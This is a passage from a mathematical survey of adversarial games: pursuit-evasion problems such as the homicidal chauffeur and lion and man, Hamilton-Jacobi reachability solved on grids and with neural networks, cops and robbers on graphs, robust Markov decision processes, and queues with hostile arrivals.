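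$$\ell < \mu \arcsin \mu + \sqrt{1-\mu^2} - 1 .$$

The critical radius is 0.03 turning radii for a pedestrian with a quarter of the car's speed and 0.30 for one with three quarters. For a car with a turning radius of 10 metres and a pedestrian half as fast, it is 1.28 metres. In *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha use the same condition when the turning radius is at least two and a half times the capture radius. When one car is not enough, they send several nose to tail to encircle the pedestrian. In their analysis, the number of cars that guarantees capture grows without limit as the pedestrian's speed approaches the cars' speed.

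Above the critical radius the barriers stay open, and the driver can catch the pedestrian from any position. If the pedestrian is beside the car and inside its turning circle, the driver first has to turn away to gain room. During part of this manoeuvre the pedestrian's best reply is to run after the car.

The inequality $\mu^2 + \ell^2 < 1$ does not guarantee capture in finite time, although Mahapatra and colleagues repeat the claim that it does and attribute it to Isaacs. The inequality holds for $\mu = 1/2$ and $\ell = 0.1$, where the pedestrian can escape. In Merz's analysis, it is a necessary condition for the barrier to exist. Merz also found that early researchers had underestimated the game's complexity. Isaacs's solution covers only some combinations of $\mu$ and $\ell$, and the complete solution takes more than twenty different forms.

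Mahapatra and colleagues mainly study a pedestrian whose top speed the driver does not know. From many positions, including those in the quarter-turn example, a slower pedestrian is caught sooner, so pretending to be slow has a disadvantage. But the barriers for two different speeds never cross, and from positions between them, a driver who thinks the pedestrian is slow may choose the wrong turn. The researchers found numerically that starting slowly and then speeding up delays capture from some positions.

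### Lion and man

In simple pursuit, the capture time grows without limit as the evader's speed approaches the pursuer's. In an open plane, an equally fast evader can run away. Richard Rado asked what happens when the players are confined to a disc. In his problem, a lion and a man are points with the same top speed, and the lion wins if it reaches the man's exact position.

For years mathematicians thought that the lion wins by staying on the line from the centre to the man and using any spare speed to move outwards. If the man runs round the edge of a disc of radius 1 and the lion starts at the centre, the lion's path is a semicircle of radius 1/2. Its length is $\pi/2$, a quarter of the disc's circumference, so the lion catches the man after he has run a quarter of a lap. In *Lion and Man*, Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009) explain that this argument wrongly assumes that the man should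 stay on the edge.

In 1952 Abram Besicovitch found a way for the man to escape. The man runs in straight steps of lengths $t_1, t_2, t_3, \dots$. In each step he runs at a right angle to the line through the centre and his position at the start of the step. He runs into the half of the disc that does not contain the lion, or into either half if the lion is on the line. Every point on this step's path is closer to his starting point than to any other point on the line. The lion starts elsewhere on the line or beyond it, so it always has farther to run than the man, and he is safe during every step.

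He also has to stay inside the arena without running out of time. Since each step is at a right angle to the radius, Pythagoras's theorem gives his distance $r$ from the centre:

$$r_{i+1}^2 = r_i^2 + t_i^2 .$$

The man needs step lengths whose sum is infinite, so that the steps cover all future time, and whose squares have a small sum. Steps of length $0.6/i$ work if he starts halfway to the edge. The sum of $1/i$ is infinite, and the sum of $1/i^2$ is $\pi^2/6$, so $r^2$ never exceeds $0.25 + 0.36 \times 1.645 = 0.84$. He stays within 0.92 of the centre, and the lion never catches him.

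When both players react without delay, a winning strategy for the man does not rule out one for the lion, because there may be no pair of paths in which each is the correct response to the other. Besicovitch's strategy avoids this problem because the man commits himself for a whole step at a time. The lion's strategy then determines the lion's path during that step, so the two paths build up step by step, and the man survives. The lion therefore has no winning strategy in the disc. Bollobás and colleagues constructed other spaces in which both players have winning strategies: the lion can guarantee capture by a fixed time, and the man can guarantee survival for ever. At most one player can have a winning strategy if the players take turns to move for a short time, or if each reacts only after a fixed delay. But a delay would also prevent the lion from staying on the same radius as the man,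 which is a natural way to chase him.

The man escapes only under assumptions that no real chase satisfies. Barmak (2017) notes in *Lion and man in non-metric spaces* that the lion can get arbitrarily close to the man, so a lion with any reach wins. Hallard Croft showed that the lion also wins if there is a limit on how sharply the man can turn, though not by staying on the same radius as him. *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (2020) reports that two lions can catch the man in the disc, and that catching him in an $n$-dimensional ball takes exactly $n$ lions.

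## Computing pursuit strategies with grids, neural networks and graphs

Few pursuit games have solutions as simple as the Apollonius circle. The homicidal chauffeur game has only two state variables, yet its solution takes more than twenty forms, and most encounters between real vehicles have no known solution formula. Engineers therefore solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation numerically, working backwards in time from the moment of capture.

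### Working backwards on a grid

Capture time is an awkward payoff for a computer because it can jump, as it did for the pedestrian 0.072 turning radii to the side of the car's line. The closest approach, $s + 0.128$, changed smoothly through the same point, so numerical methods usually take the closest approach as the payoff. Let $g(x)$ be the distance between the players in state $x$ minus the capture radius. Let $V(\tau, x)$ be the smallest value that $g$ reaches within the next $\tau$ units of time when the pursuer tries to make it small and the evader tries to keep it large. At $\tau = 0$ it equals $g(x)$. With $H(x,p) = \min_u \max_w p \cdot f(x,u,w)$, as before, a short extra time $h$ changes it to

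$$V(\tau + h, x) \approx \min\big\{\, g(x),\; V(\tau, x) + h\, H(x, \nabla V(\tau,x)) \,\big\}.$$

The outer minimum covers the case in which the players never get closer than they are now. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that the viscosity solution of an equation of this kind is zero or negative at exactly those states from which the pursuer can force capture in the available time. Engineers call this set of states the backward reachable tube, and an aircraft that must avoid another has to stay out of it.

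In simple pursuit, the tube grows at a steady rate. Suppose the pursuer's speed is 2, the evader's speed is 1 and the capture radius is 1. At distance $r$, the starting function is $g = r - 1$, which has slope 1. When both players move optimally, the distance shrinks at speed 1, so $H = -1$. Each time step of 0.1 therefore lowers $V$ by 0.1 near the edge of the tube and moves the edge outwards by 0.1. After 20 steps, $V = r - 3$ near the edge, so the pursuer can force capture within 2 units of time from any distance up to 3.

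In harder games a computer stores $V$ at the points of a grid, estimates the slopes from differences between neighbouring points, and repeats the step until it has covered the time horizon. *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (Mitchell and Tomlin, 2002) describes a tool that does this with the level-set methods of Stanley Osher and James Sethian. These methods find the edge of the tube as the place where $V$ is zero instead of tracking it directly, so the edge can split or merge without special treatment. The slopes of $V$ also determine both players' strategies.

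A variant handles an evader trying to reach a target, as in the target-guarding problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, defines the reach-avoid set as the states from which a system can reach a target while obeying its constraints at all times. If the constraint is to stay clear of the guard, this is the set of positions from which the evader can reach the target despite the guard.

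The obstacle is memory. A grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points in three dimensions and $100^6 = 10^{12}$ in six. At eight bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes 8 terabytes for a single time step. Halving its spacing multiplies the storage by 64 and the work by about 128, because the time steps must shrink as well.

Sometimes a change of coordinates reduces the number of variables enough to make a grid practical. A standard test has two aircraft with limited turning rates, each described by two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six state variables. Only the pursuer's position and heading relative to the evader matter, so three variables are enough. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) solved the three-variable version on a grid of $81^3$ points, about half a million, and used it to recover the solution to the six-variable version, which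 would have needed $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ points. For systems without such a symmetry, Mitchell and Tomlin compute lower-dimensional projections of the tube, each large enough that any error is on the safe side.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which stores $V$ in a neural network instead of a table. The network, with weights $\theta$, takes the time $\tau$ and the state $x$ and returns an estimate $V_\theta(\tau,x)$. The networks that Givens and colleagues tested have three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights, even for a system with thirteen state variables.

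Training needs no solved examples. In the limit of short steps, the formula above becomes the condition

$$\max\big\{\, \partial_\tau V - H(x, \nabla V),\; V - g(x) \,\big\} = 0 .$$

The residual is the left-hand side evaluated for the network. The computer draws random times and states, 65,536 at a time in these tests, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average size of the residual. It starts with small $\tau$ and gradually increases it, because the solution at each $\tau$ depends on the solution at smaller values. A later version builds in the starting condition by writing $V_\theta$ as $g(x)$ plus $\tau$ times the network's output.

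A solution with a small loss can still be unsafe, because the loss is an average and safety depends on the worst case. In the corridor from the previous section, suppose we round off the three kinks of the wrong zigzag solution, each over a width of 0.001. The result is smooth and satisfies the equation everywhere outside the rounded corners. Its average residual is at most 0.0015, but it gives an exit time of almost 0 from the middle, where the true time is 1.

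A bound on the residual everywhere would be enough to identify every dangerous state. Givens and colleagues prove that if $V_\theta \le g$ and $\partial_\tau V_\theta - H(x,\nabla V_\theta)$ never exceeds $\delta$, then $V_\theta \le V + \delta\tau$. The states with $V_\theta \le \delta\tau$ therefore include every dangerous state, and all of them can be treated as dangerous. DeepReach's loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although an overestimate can make a dangerous state look safe, while an underestimate only makes the aircraft over-cautious.

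Their own method, ConDR, errs on the side of caution. It builds $V_\theta \le g$ into the network and trains $\partial_\tau V_\theta - H$ towards $-\varepsilon$ instead of 0, so that an error smaller than $\varepsilon$ is harmless. The target function is at most $\varepsilon\tau$ below the true value. This alone would reward a network for classifying every state as dangerous, as happened in one test, so another loss term penalises $V_\theta$ for being lower than necessary.

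Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and with MADR, a 2025 method that adds simulated runs against an adversary to the training signal. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes MADR as the two-player extension of an earlier one-player method. The table gives the share of dangerous states that each network classified as safe, and a bound $\delta$ on the residual estimated from 200,000 random samples.

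| Problem | State variables | Adversary | Dangerous states missed: DeepReach, MADR, ConDR | Sampled $\delta$: DeepReach, MADR, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | yes | 0.22%, 2.66%, 0.09% | 0.018, 0.056, 0.004 |
| Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 6 | yes | 1.23%, 1.96%, 0.06% | 0.056, 0.158, 0.033 |
| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | no | no exact solution | 0.083, 0.128, 0.054 |
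| Quadrotor avoiding a cylinder | 13 | no | no exact solution | 0.231, 0.327, 0.158 |

Because of its caution, ConDR misclassified 0.65% of the safe states as dangerous in six dimensions, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. The two largest problems have no adversary, so the largest true game tested has six variables and is derived from a three-variable game.

The sampled $\delta$ is a weaker bound than the theorem requires. With 99.9% confidence, the residual stays below it on 99% of the sampled domain, but an opponent can steer towards the remaining 1%. Givens and colleagues simulated the six-variable encounter from positions that the exact solution marks as safe, letting the network take over steering whenever its estimate indicated danger. With ConDR the aircraft still collided in 2.1% of runs against a pursuer that always turned towards it, and in 7.8% against one that followed a trained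 DeepReach network. Perfect evasion would have avoided all of these collisions, so the figures measure a loss relative to the value of the game. They are lower bounds on the loss to a best response, because neither pursuer trained against ConDR.

Some methods add a verification step that covers every state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies such a step to a moving point, a unicycle and a robot arm. Before verification, the network classed part of a hazard as safe, and the verified version corrected this. A baseline network could pass the check only by shrinking its safe set, often to nothing. These systems are much smaller than a chase between two drones.

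Another limitation is that DeepReach must compute $H$ at every sample, which is easy when a formula gives the best control, such as hard left or hard right. For vehicles without such a formula, *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) solves the small game between the two controls numerically during training.

### Cops and robbers

The game of cops and robbers models a chase on a network, such as a city's streets, without differential equations. It is played on a graph, which is a set of points called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. One player places $k$ cops on vertices, and then the other places a robber. In every round, each cop stays put or moves along an edge to a neighbouring vertex, and then the robber does the same. Both players see all positions. The cops win if one of them ever shares a vertex with the robber; otherwise the robber wins. The cop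 number of a graph is the smallest $k$ for which the cops can guarantee a win.

One cop wins on any tree, a connected graph without closed loops, by always stepping towards the robber. Any two vertices of a tree are joined by only one path, so the robber can never get past the cop, and the part of the tree the robber can reach shrinks until nothing is left. One cop fails on a loop of four vertices, because the robber can start at the vertex opposite the cop and, whenever the cop moves, take one step in the same direction round the loop. Two cops who start on opposite vertices of this loop win on their first move.

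A computer can find the winner by working backwards, much as value iteration does. There are $n^{k+1}$ ways to place $k$ cops and a robber on $n$ vertices. Petr, Portier and Versteegen (2021), in *A faster algorithm for Cops and Robbers*, also record whose move it is and let the cops move one at a time instead of together.

1. Mark every position in which a cop and the robber share a vertex.
2. When a cop is to move, mark the position if at least one move leads to a marked position.
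3. When the robber is to move, mark the position only if every move leads to a marked position. A counter for each such position starts at the number of the robber's options and drops by one whenever one of them becomes marked. At zero, the robber has no way out.
4. Stop when no more positions can be marked. The cops win if they have a starting placement for which every reply by the robber is marked.

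On the loop of four vertices with one cop, there are 16 placements and 32 positions. Step 1 marks the 8 captures, and step 2 marks the 8 positions in which the cop is next to the robber and has the move. Then the marking stops, because a robber next to the cop can step to the opposite vertex and a robber already there can stay. Wherever the cop starts, the position with the robber on the opposite vertex remains unmarked, so the robber wins.

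The running time is of order $k\,n^{k+2}$, compared with $n^{2k+2}$ for the best earlier algorithm. With 100 vertices and three cops, that is about $3 \times 10^{10}$ steps instead of $10^{16}$. The algorithm saves this work by moving the cops one at a time, so it never has to list their joint moves. A small change also lets it record how many moves a capture takes. *Reproducing the k-copwin Algorithm* (Mann, Muise and Meger, 2026) provides a Python implementation. Exhaustive computation of this kind has settled small cases, and *4-cop-win graphs have at least 19 vertices* (2020) combines it with mathematical arguments.

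The number of placements grows exponentially with the number of cops, just as the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. Five cops and a robber on 100 vertices have $10^{12}$ placements, as many as the points of the six-dimensional grid. For a fixed number of cops the running time is polynomial, but when the number is part of the input, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Kinnersley (2013) proved this in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete*, confirming a 1995 conjecture. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

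The chases can also be long. A single cop who can win can do so within $n-4$ rounds, except on the smallest graphs. *Bounds on the length of a game of Cops and Robbers* (Kinnersley, 2017) shows that with a larger fixed number $k$ of cops, capture can take a number of rounds proportional to $n^{k+1}$, the number of ways to place the cops and the robber.

### How many cops are enough

Henri Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$ cops is enough on every connected graph with $n$ vertices. Some graphs built from finite geometries need about that many. For decades the best upper bound was about $n / 2^{\sqrt{\log_2 n}}$, only slightly below $n$, and even the weak Meyniel conjecture was open. The weak conjecture states that a constant multiple of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ cops is enough for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

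In November 2026, Erde proved in *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture* that on the order of $n^{3/4} \ln n$ cops are always enough. Jesse Geneson independently obtained essentially the same bound. Erde developed the initial proof strategy with ChatGPT 6.1 Sol. Ignoring constants, for $n = 2^{100}$ the old bound is $2^{90}$, the new one is about $2^{81}$, and the full Meyniel conjecture, which is still open, would give $2^{50}$.

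The proof begins with a robber who picks a whole route at random from a known distribution. A single cop randomly guesses where the robber will be at some later time, goes there, and then follows the likely route backwards to meet the robber on the way. The robber's moves reveal information about the route that the guess did not use, and each bit of this unused information at most halves the cop's chance of success. A position among $n$ vertices contains at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Erde lists $2T+1$ plans of this kind over $T$ rounds and shows that their unused information adds up to at most $(T+D)\log_2 n$ bits, where $D$ is the diameter, the greatest distance between two vertices. If $T$ is much larger than $D$, some plan leaves about half of $\log_2 n$ bits unused and so succeeds with probability about $1/\sqrt n$.

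To stop a robber who does not move at random, the first cop follows a strategy that intercepts a share $1/\sqrt n$ of the robber's possible routes. Each further cop intercepts the same share of the routes that remain, until none is left. This takes about $D\sqrt n$ cops, up to logarithmic factors, so Meyniel's conjecture nearly holds for graphs of small diameter $D$.

For other graphs, Erde first reduces the diameter. One cop can guard a shortest path between two vertices, because the robber has no shorter route between any two points on it. About $n/d$ cops can therefore guard paths longer than $d$ until every remaining region has diameter at most $d$, and another $d\sqrt n$ cops can then catch the robber. Both numbers are $n^{3/4}$ when $d = n^{1/4}$.

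### Pursuers that learn by playing

Reinforcement learning trains a pursuer by trial and error in a simulator, without solving the equation or listing the positions. *Approximate exploitability* pointed out, for other games, that a strategy's win rate against chosen opponents does not show how well it does against an opponent's best response.

Most of the spacecraft work reports the former. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, describes a pursuer by Yang and colleagues that plans the long approach by optimisation and hands over to a trained network at close range. Random trials varied the starting states and evasion strategies but included only evaders the designers had thought of, so the capture rate is weak evidence of how the pursuer would do against an evader who has studied it. Another system in the survey learns to pursue despite a delay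 between decision and action, and was simulated on two tasks. A third trains a whole swarm to chase another swarm. Zheng and colleagues used Q-learning to find the pursuer's control rule in a game with linear dynamics, without knowing the equations of motion. Linear games with quadratic costs have exact equilibria, which makes a learned rule of this type easier to check.

Pursuit strategies for drones are harder to check because the game has too many state variables for a grid to supply the true value for comparison. The quadrotor in the table has 13, so a chase between two of them can have 26. *AgilePE* (2026) trains drones by self-play, in which the pursuer and the evader learn against each other. Self-play produces a stronger opponent than a fixed script, but a pursuer can become good at catching its current partner and still lose to an evader that moves differently, so a high capture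 rate against that partner does not establish an equilibrium. Littman's Q-learning soccer players, for example, beat a random player but not the challengers trained against them. The equivalent test for a drone is to freeze the pursuer and train a new evader against it from scratch, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

On graphs, learned pursuit strategies can be tested exactly. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) aims to train pursuers that can play on graphs that were not in their training set. With two pursuers on 100 vertices, there are about three million positions, few enough for the marking algorithm to compute the shortest capture time that the pursuers can guarantee. If the learned pursuers' moves are held fixed, a second pass over the same positions finds the evader's best response and the resulting capture time. The difference between the two capture times is the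 exploitability.

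## Control problems with nature as the opponent

In the queue, nature acts as the controller's opponent by setting the arrival rates. An engineer who is unsure how a warehouse or a power plant will respond to a decision can model it the same way, by listing the ways the system might behave and letting nature choose among them. This turns the control problem into a zero-sum game, and the controller's guarantee holds as long as the real system behaves in one of the listed ways.

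The main objection is that worst-case play is too cautious. McMahan (2006), in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, concedes that a free adversary will force extremely unlikely events, and that guarding against them can distort the whole plan. The usual reply is to limit what nature may do. In one of McMahan's models the transition probabilities are known, and nature can only choose one cost table from a list. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the controller uses action $a$ in state $s$. The expected total cost under a cost table $c$ is

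$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$. One linear programme can therefore minimise the largest of these sums over the whole list. For problems of realistic size McMahan found this programme too slow, and replaced it with a method that repeatedly solves ordinary one-player problems and runs more than ten times faster.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with only one player. In a robust Markov decision process, nature chooses the transition probabilities from a given set, called the uncertainty set. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and the current theory dates from two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

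Data can determine the size of the set. If an analyst estimates the probabilities from past transitions and uses as the set a region that contains the true ones with probability 95%, the resulting strategy's cost guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. Grand-Clément (2026) sets this result as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

Let $\mathcal{P}_s$ be the set of transition probabilities that nature may choose in state $s$, and let $x_a$ be the probability that the controller picks action $a$. The robust Bellman equation is

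$$v(s) = \min_{x} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a x_a \Big[\, g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

This is the Shapley equation with nature as the second player, and the same contraction argument shows that it has exactly one solution.

The equation is simplest when nature can choose separately for every state and action. Nature's worst probabilities for one action then do not depend on how often the controller uses the others, so the controller needs no randomness:

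$$v(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Big[\, g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big].$$

For example, suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and these states have later costs 0, 5 and 10. The expected later cost is 2. If nature may shift up to 0.1 of probability, it moves that amount from the state with the lowest cost to the one with the highest, and the expected later cost rises to 3. In effect nature moves after seeing the action, as in a turn-based game. If nature must instead choose one set of probabilities for all the actions in a state, the two players move simultaneously and the controller may have to randomise.

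Both versions assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. The set of all its choices is then a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Play lasts one stage and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A the controller pays 1 with probability $p$. In B the controller either pays 1/2 for certain or takes a gamble that costs 1 with probability $1-p$. Nature chooses $p$, which is the same in both states.

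The robust Bellman equation treats the states separately. It assigns A a cost of 1, from $p = 1$, and B a cost of 1/2, because the gamble could cost 1 if $p = 0$. The average is 3/4. But a controller who always gambles in B has an average cost of $\frac12 p + \frac12(1-p) = \frac12$, whatever nature does. The equation overstates the cost because it lets nature choose $p = 1$ in one state and $p = 0$ in the other. It also gives the wrong action in B. The gamble is best there if play might have started in A, but the safe payment is best if play was certain to start in B, so the current state alone does not determine the best action.

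Rectangularity is almost the weakest assumption that avoids this. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) established that only rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. More precisely, Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right cost for every table of stage costs, every starting distribution and every discount factor exactly when the convex hull of the uncertainty set (the set of all weighted averages of its members) is rectangular across states.

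Some other uncertainty sets become tractable if the costs are restricted. In one family, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions shared across states. Dynamic programming works for this family when the stage cost does not depend on the next state. If the cost does depend on the next state, even finding the worst case for a fixed strategy is NP-hard.

A drawback of rectangularity is that it allows every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once. In 2012 Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed capping the number of times that nature may depart from the estimates. If nature chooses its departures during play, the number remaining can be added to the state, and dynamic programming applies again.

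Whether the controller can learn from experience depends on how nature chooses. Suppose a controller repeatedly picks one of two buttons. One leads to a free state and the other to a state with cost 1, and play then returns to the buttons. Nature decides in advance which button is which. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the best stationary strategy is to press each button with probability 1/2, which has an expected cost of 2.37. A controller who remembers the first result has an expected cost of 0.45. Memory doesn't help if nature can choose afresh at every visit, or if it can fix a probability of 1/2 that each button leads to the free state. Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty set is closed, convex and rectangular across states, the game has a value and some stationary strategy is optimal even among strategies with memory.

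### How hard the robust problem is

Without rectangularity, computing the worst case can be hard even when the controller has nothing to decide. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the problem of finding a tour of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. A token moves along the edges, and the controller receives 1 each time it is at the starting vertex. Nature chooses the probabilities of the moves, but those entering each vertex must add up to 1, just as those leaving it do. This rule links the probabilities at different vertices and ensures that the token returns to the start after at most $n$ steps on average, where $n$ is the number of vertices. By delaying the returns, nature can hold the controller's discounted income down to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the graph has a tour, so computing nature's best choice would settle whether a tour exists.

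*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) shows that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst case for general non-rectangular sets in time polynomial in the size of the input and the digits of accuracy. This result does not cover every useful set, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an evaluation method for sets that bound the deviation from the estimates in an $L_p$ norm. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that, even with rectangular transitions, finding a near-optimal strategy is NP-hard if the costs are also uncertain and linked across states. McMahan's linear programme handles linked costs when the transitions are known.

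For uncertainty sets that are rectangular across states and actions, the theory advanced quickly in 2026. Robust policy iteration is Hoffman and Karp's method with nature giving the best responses. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, proved that it is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor when nature may change each probability by at most a given amount. This does not follow from Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's bound for games with turns, as researchers had previously assumed, because translating the problem into such a game gives nature one action for each corner of its uncertainty set, and the number of corners can be exponential.

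*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers any set described by linear inequalities, but its bound is only polynomial, because each round solves linear programmes. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, added a strongly polynomial bound for sets that limit the total change in the probabilities, along with hardness results for some other norms. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sharpened the bounds. For $S$ states and $A$ state-action pairs, limits on each probability or on the total change require a number of operations of order

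$$(A-S+1)\,(S^4 + AS),$$

where the earlier analysis had $S^6$ in place of $S^4$.

Zhong and Ye also encoded all of policy iteration in a single linear programme of polynomial size, whose solutions give the exact value and every optimal stationary strategy. In October they could say only that a strongly polynomial method for all sets described by linear inequalities would require one for linear programming. OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November is a strongly polynomial method for linear programming, so all problems with these sets can now be solved in strongly polynomial time at any fixed discount factor.

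This does not extend to sets that are rectangular only across states, because the values can then be irrational. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and $\gamma = 1/2$, and its only optimal stationary strategy plays one action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$. The fixed-point search of Lu and colleagues still approximates the value in polynomial time, even when the discount factor is part of the input, because the robust Bellman equation defines the kind of map that the search requires.

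### Queues with hostile arrivals

In the ordinary multiclass queue, one server chooses among several classes of customer. A customer of class $i$ costs $c_i$ per minute of waiting and takes $1/\mu_i$ minutes to serve on average. Suppose one customer of class $i$ and one of class $j$ are waiting. Serving $i$ first delays $j$ by an average of $1/\mu_i$ minutes, which costs $c_j/\mu_i$. Serving $j$ first costs $c_i/\mu_j$. Serving $i$ first is therefore better when $c_i \mu_i > c_j \mu_j$. The $c\mu$ rule is to always serve the waiting class with the largest $c_i \mu_i$. If the server can interrupt a service and service times are memoryless, the rule minimises the expected waiting cost for any stream of arrivals that does not react to the server's choices.

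Now let nature choose the arrival rates after seeing the queue lengths $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$. Divide time into slots so short that at most one event occurs in each. A customer of class $i$ arrives with probability $\lambda_i$, and the customer in service, if of class $k$, leaves with probability $\mu_k$. With $e_i$ for one extra customer of class $i$, the Shapley equation is

$$v(x) = \sum_i c_i x_i + \gamma \Big\{ v(x) + \max_{\lambda} \sum_i \lambda_i \big[v(x+e_i) - v(x)\big] + \min_{k:\, x_k>0} \mu_k \big[v(x-e_k) - v(x)\big] \Big\}.$$

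When the queue is empty, the last term is zero. Nature's choice and the controller's appear in separate terms, so neither player needs to randomise. If an arrival and a departure can fall in the same slot, terms such as $v(x+e_i-e_k)$ combine the two choices, and the players may need mixed strategies.

The equilibrium of this game depends on the limits on nature. Suppose first that nature can set each arrival rate freely up to a fixed maximum. Under the $c\mu$ rule, an extra customer never shortens any queue, so nature can do no better than to use the maximum rates all the time. The $c\mu$ rule is optimal against constant rates, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The worst case is then an ordinary queueing system with arrival rates fixed at their maximum.

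If nature instead has a fixed total rate to divide among the classes, its best choice can depend on the queue lengths. Suppose that each class 1 customer costs 2 per minute and takes 1 minute to serve, each class 2 customer costs 1 per minute and takes 2 minutes, and nature may send one last customer. The $c\mu$ rule serves class 1 first. A new class 1 customer leaves after $x_1 + 1$ minutes on average and delays each class 2 customer by 1 minute, which adds $2x_1 + x_2 + 2$ to the cost. A new class 2 customer waits for everyone else and adds $x_1 + 2x_2 + 2$. Nature should therefore send whichever class already has the longer queue. With five customers of class 1 and two of class 2, a new class 1 customer adds 14 and a new class 2 customer adds 11.

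When many customers have yet to arrive, the server's choice affects what nature sends next, and the usual proof of the $c\mu$ rule no longer applies. Haugh and Wang warn that when arrival rates depend on the server's choices, the value is also harder to bound.

Shapley's proof also requires stage payoffs to be bounded, but a queue can grow without limit, so its costs may be unbounded. In *Zero-Sum Markov Games and Worst-Case Optimal Control of Queueing Systems* (1995), Eitan Altman and Arie Hordijk developed tools for games with unbounded costs, over a fixed number of stages, with discounting, and for the long-run average. They also surveyed what was known about the form of the controller's optimal strategy and nature's worst-case strategy, and extended some results from discounted to average costs. The year before, Altman had solved a case in which a controller admits or rejects packets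 at a buffer while nature varies the speed of service. The controller's optimal strategy is to admit packets until the queue reaches a threshold, randomising for at most one queue length.

### Stability against a bounded adversary

Adversarial queueing theory, which Allan Borodin, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 1996, drops the probabilities and the costs. An adversary injects packets into a network and fixes each packet's route. Every link carries one packet per step. In any $w$ consecutive steps, the adversary may inject at most $rw$ packets whose routes use the same link, where $r$ is the injection rate. The question is whether the number of packets in the network stays bounded.

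A single link with $r \le 1$ has a bounded backlog. In any period of $L$ steps at most $rL + rw$ packets arrive, and a busy link sends $L$, so the backlog never exceeds $rw$. In a network, congestion on one link can hold packets back and release them later in a burst. Borodin and colleagues showed that if the network has no directed loops, any rule that never leaves a link idle while packets wait for it is stable, even at $r = 1$. With loops, stability depends on the rule. Matthew Andrews and colleagues proved that always sending the packet that entered the network first is stable on every network for every $r < 1$. The ordinary first-come, first-served rule, which sends packets in the order they reached the link, can be unstable, and Rajat Bhattacharjee, Ashish Goel and Zvi Lotker later showed that this can happen at arbitrarily low rates.

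Proving that a rule is stable is a weaker result than computing the value of the game. A stable rule cannot collapse, but two stable rules may have very different delays. The stability analysis needs no arrival probabilities or state-by-state computation, though, so it applies to networks far too large to solve with the Shapley equation.

### A linear system with a hostile disturbance

Instead of forbidding some of nature's choices, the modeller can charge for them. Consider a system whose state is a single number, such as the deviation of a temperature from its target. The controller adds $u$ and nature adds a disturbance $w$:

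$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad \text{stage cost} = x^2 + u^2 - g^2 w^2 .$$

The controller incurs penalties for deviations and effort. Nature incurs a penalty of $g^2$ per unit of $w^2$, so a small $g$ means a strong adversary. The game has no discounting and never ends.

Try a value of the form $Px^2$. The Shapley equation becomes

$$P x^2 = \min_u \max_w \big[\, x^2 + u^2 - g^2 w^2 + P (x+u+w)^2 \big].$$

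Write $y = x+u+w$ for the next state. Setting the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $w$ to zero gives $u = -Py$ and $w = Py/g^2$. Substituting these into $y = x + u + w$ gives

$$y = \frac{x}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + P\Big(1 - \frac{1}{g^2}\Big).$$

With these choices the bracket equals $x^2 + P y^2 D = x^2 + Px^2/D$, so

$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1 + P(1 - 1/g^2)} .$$

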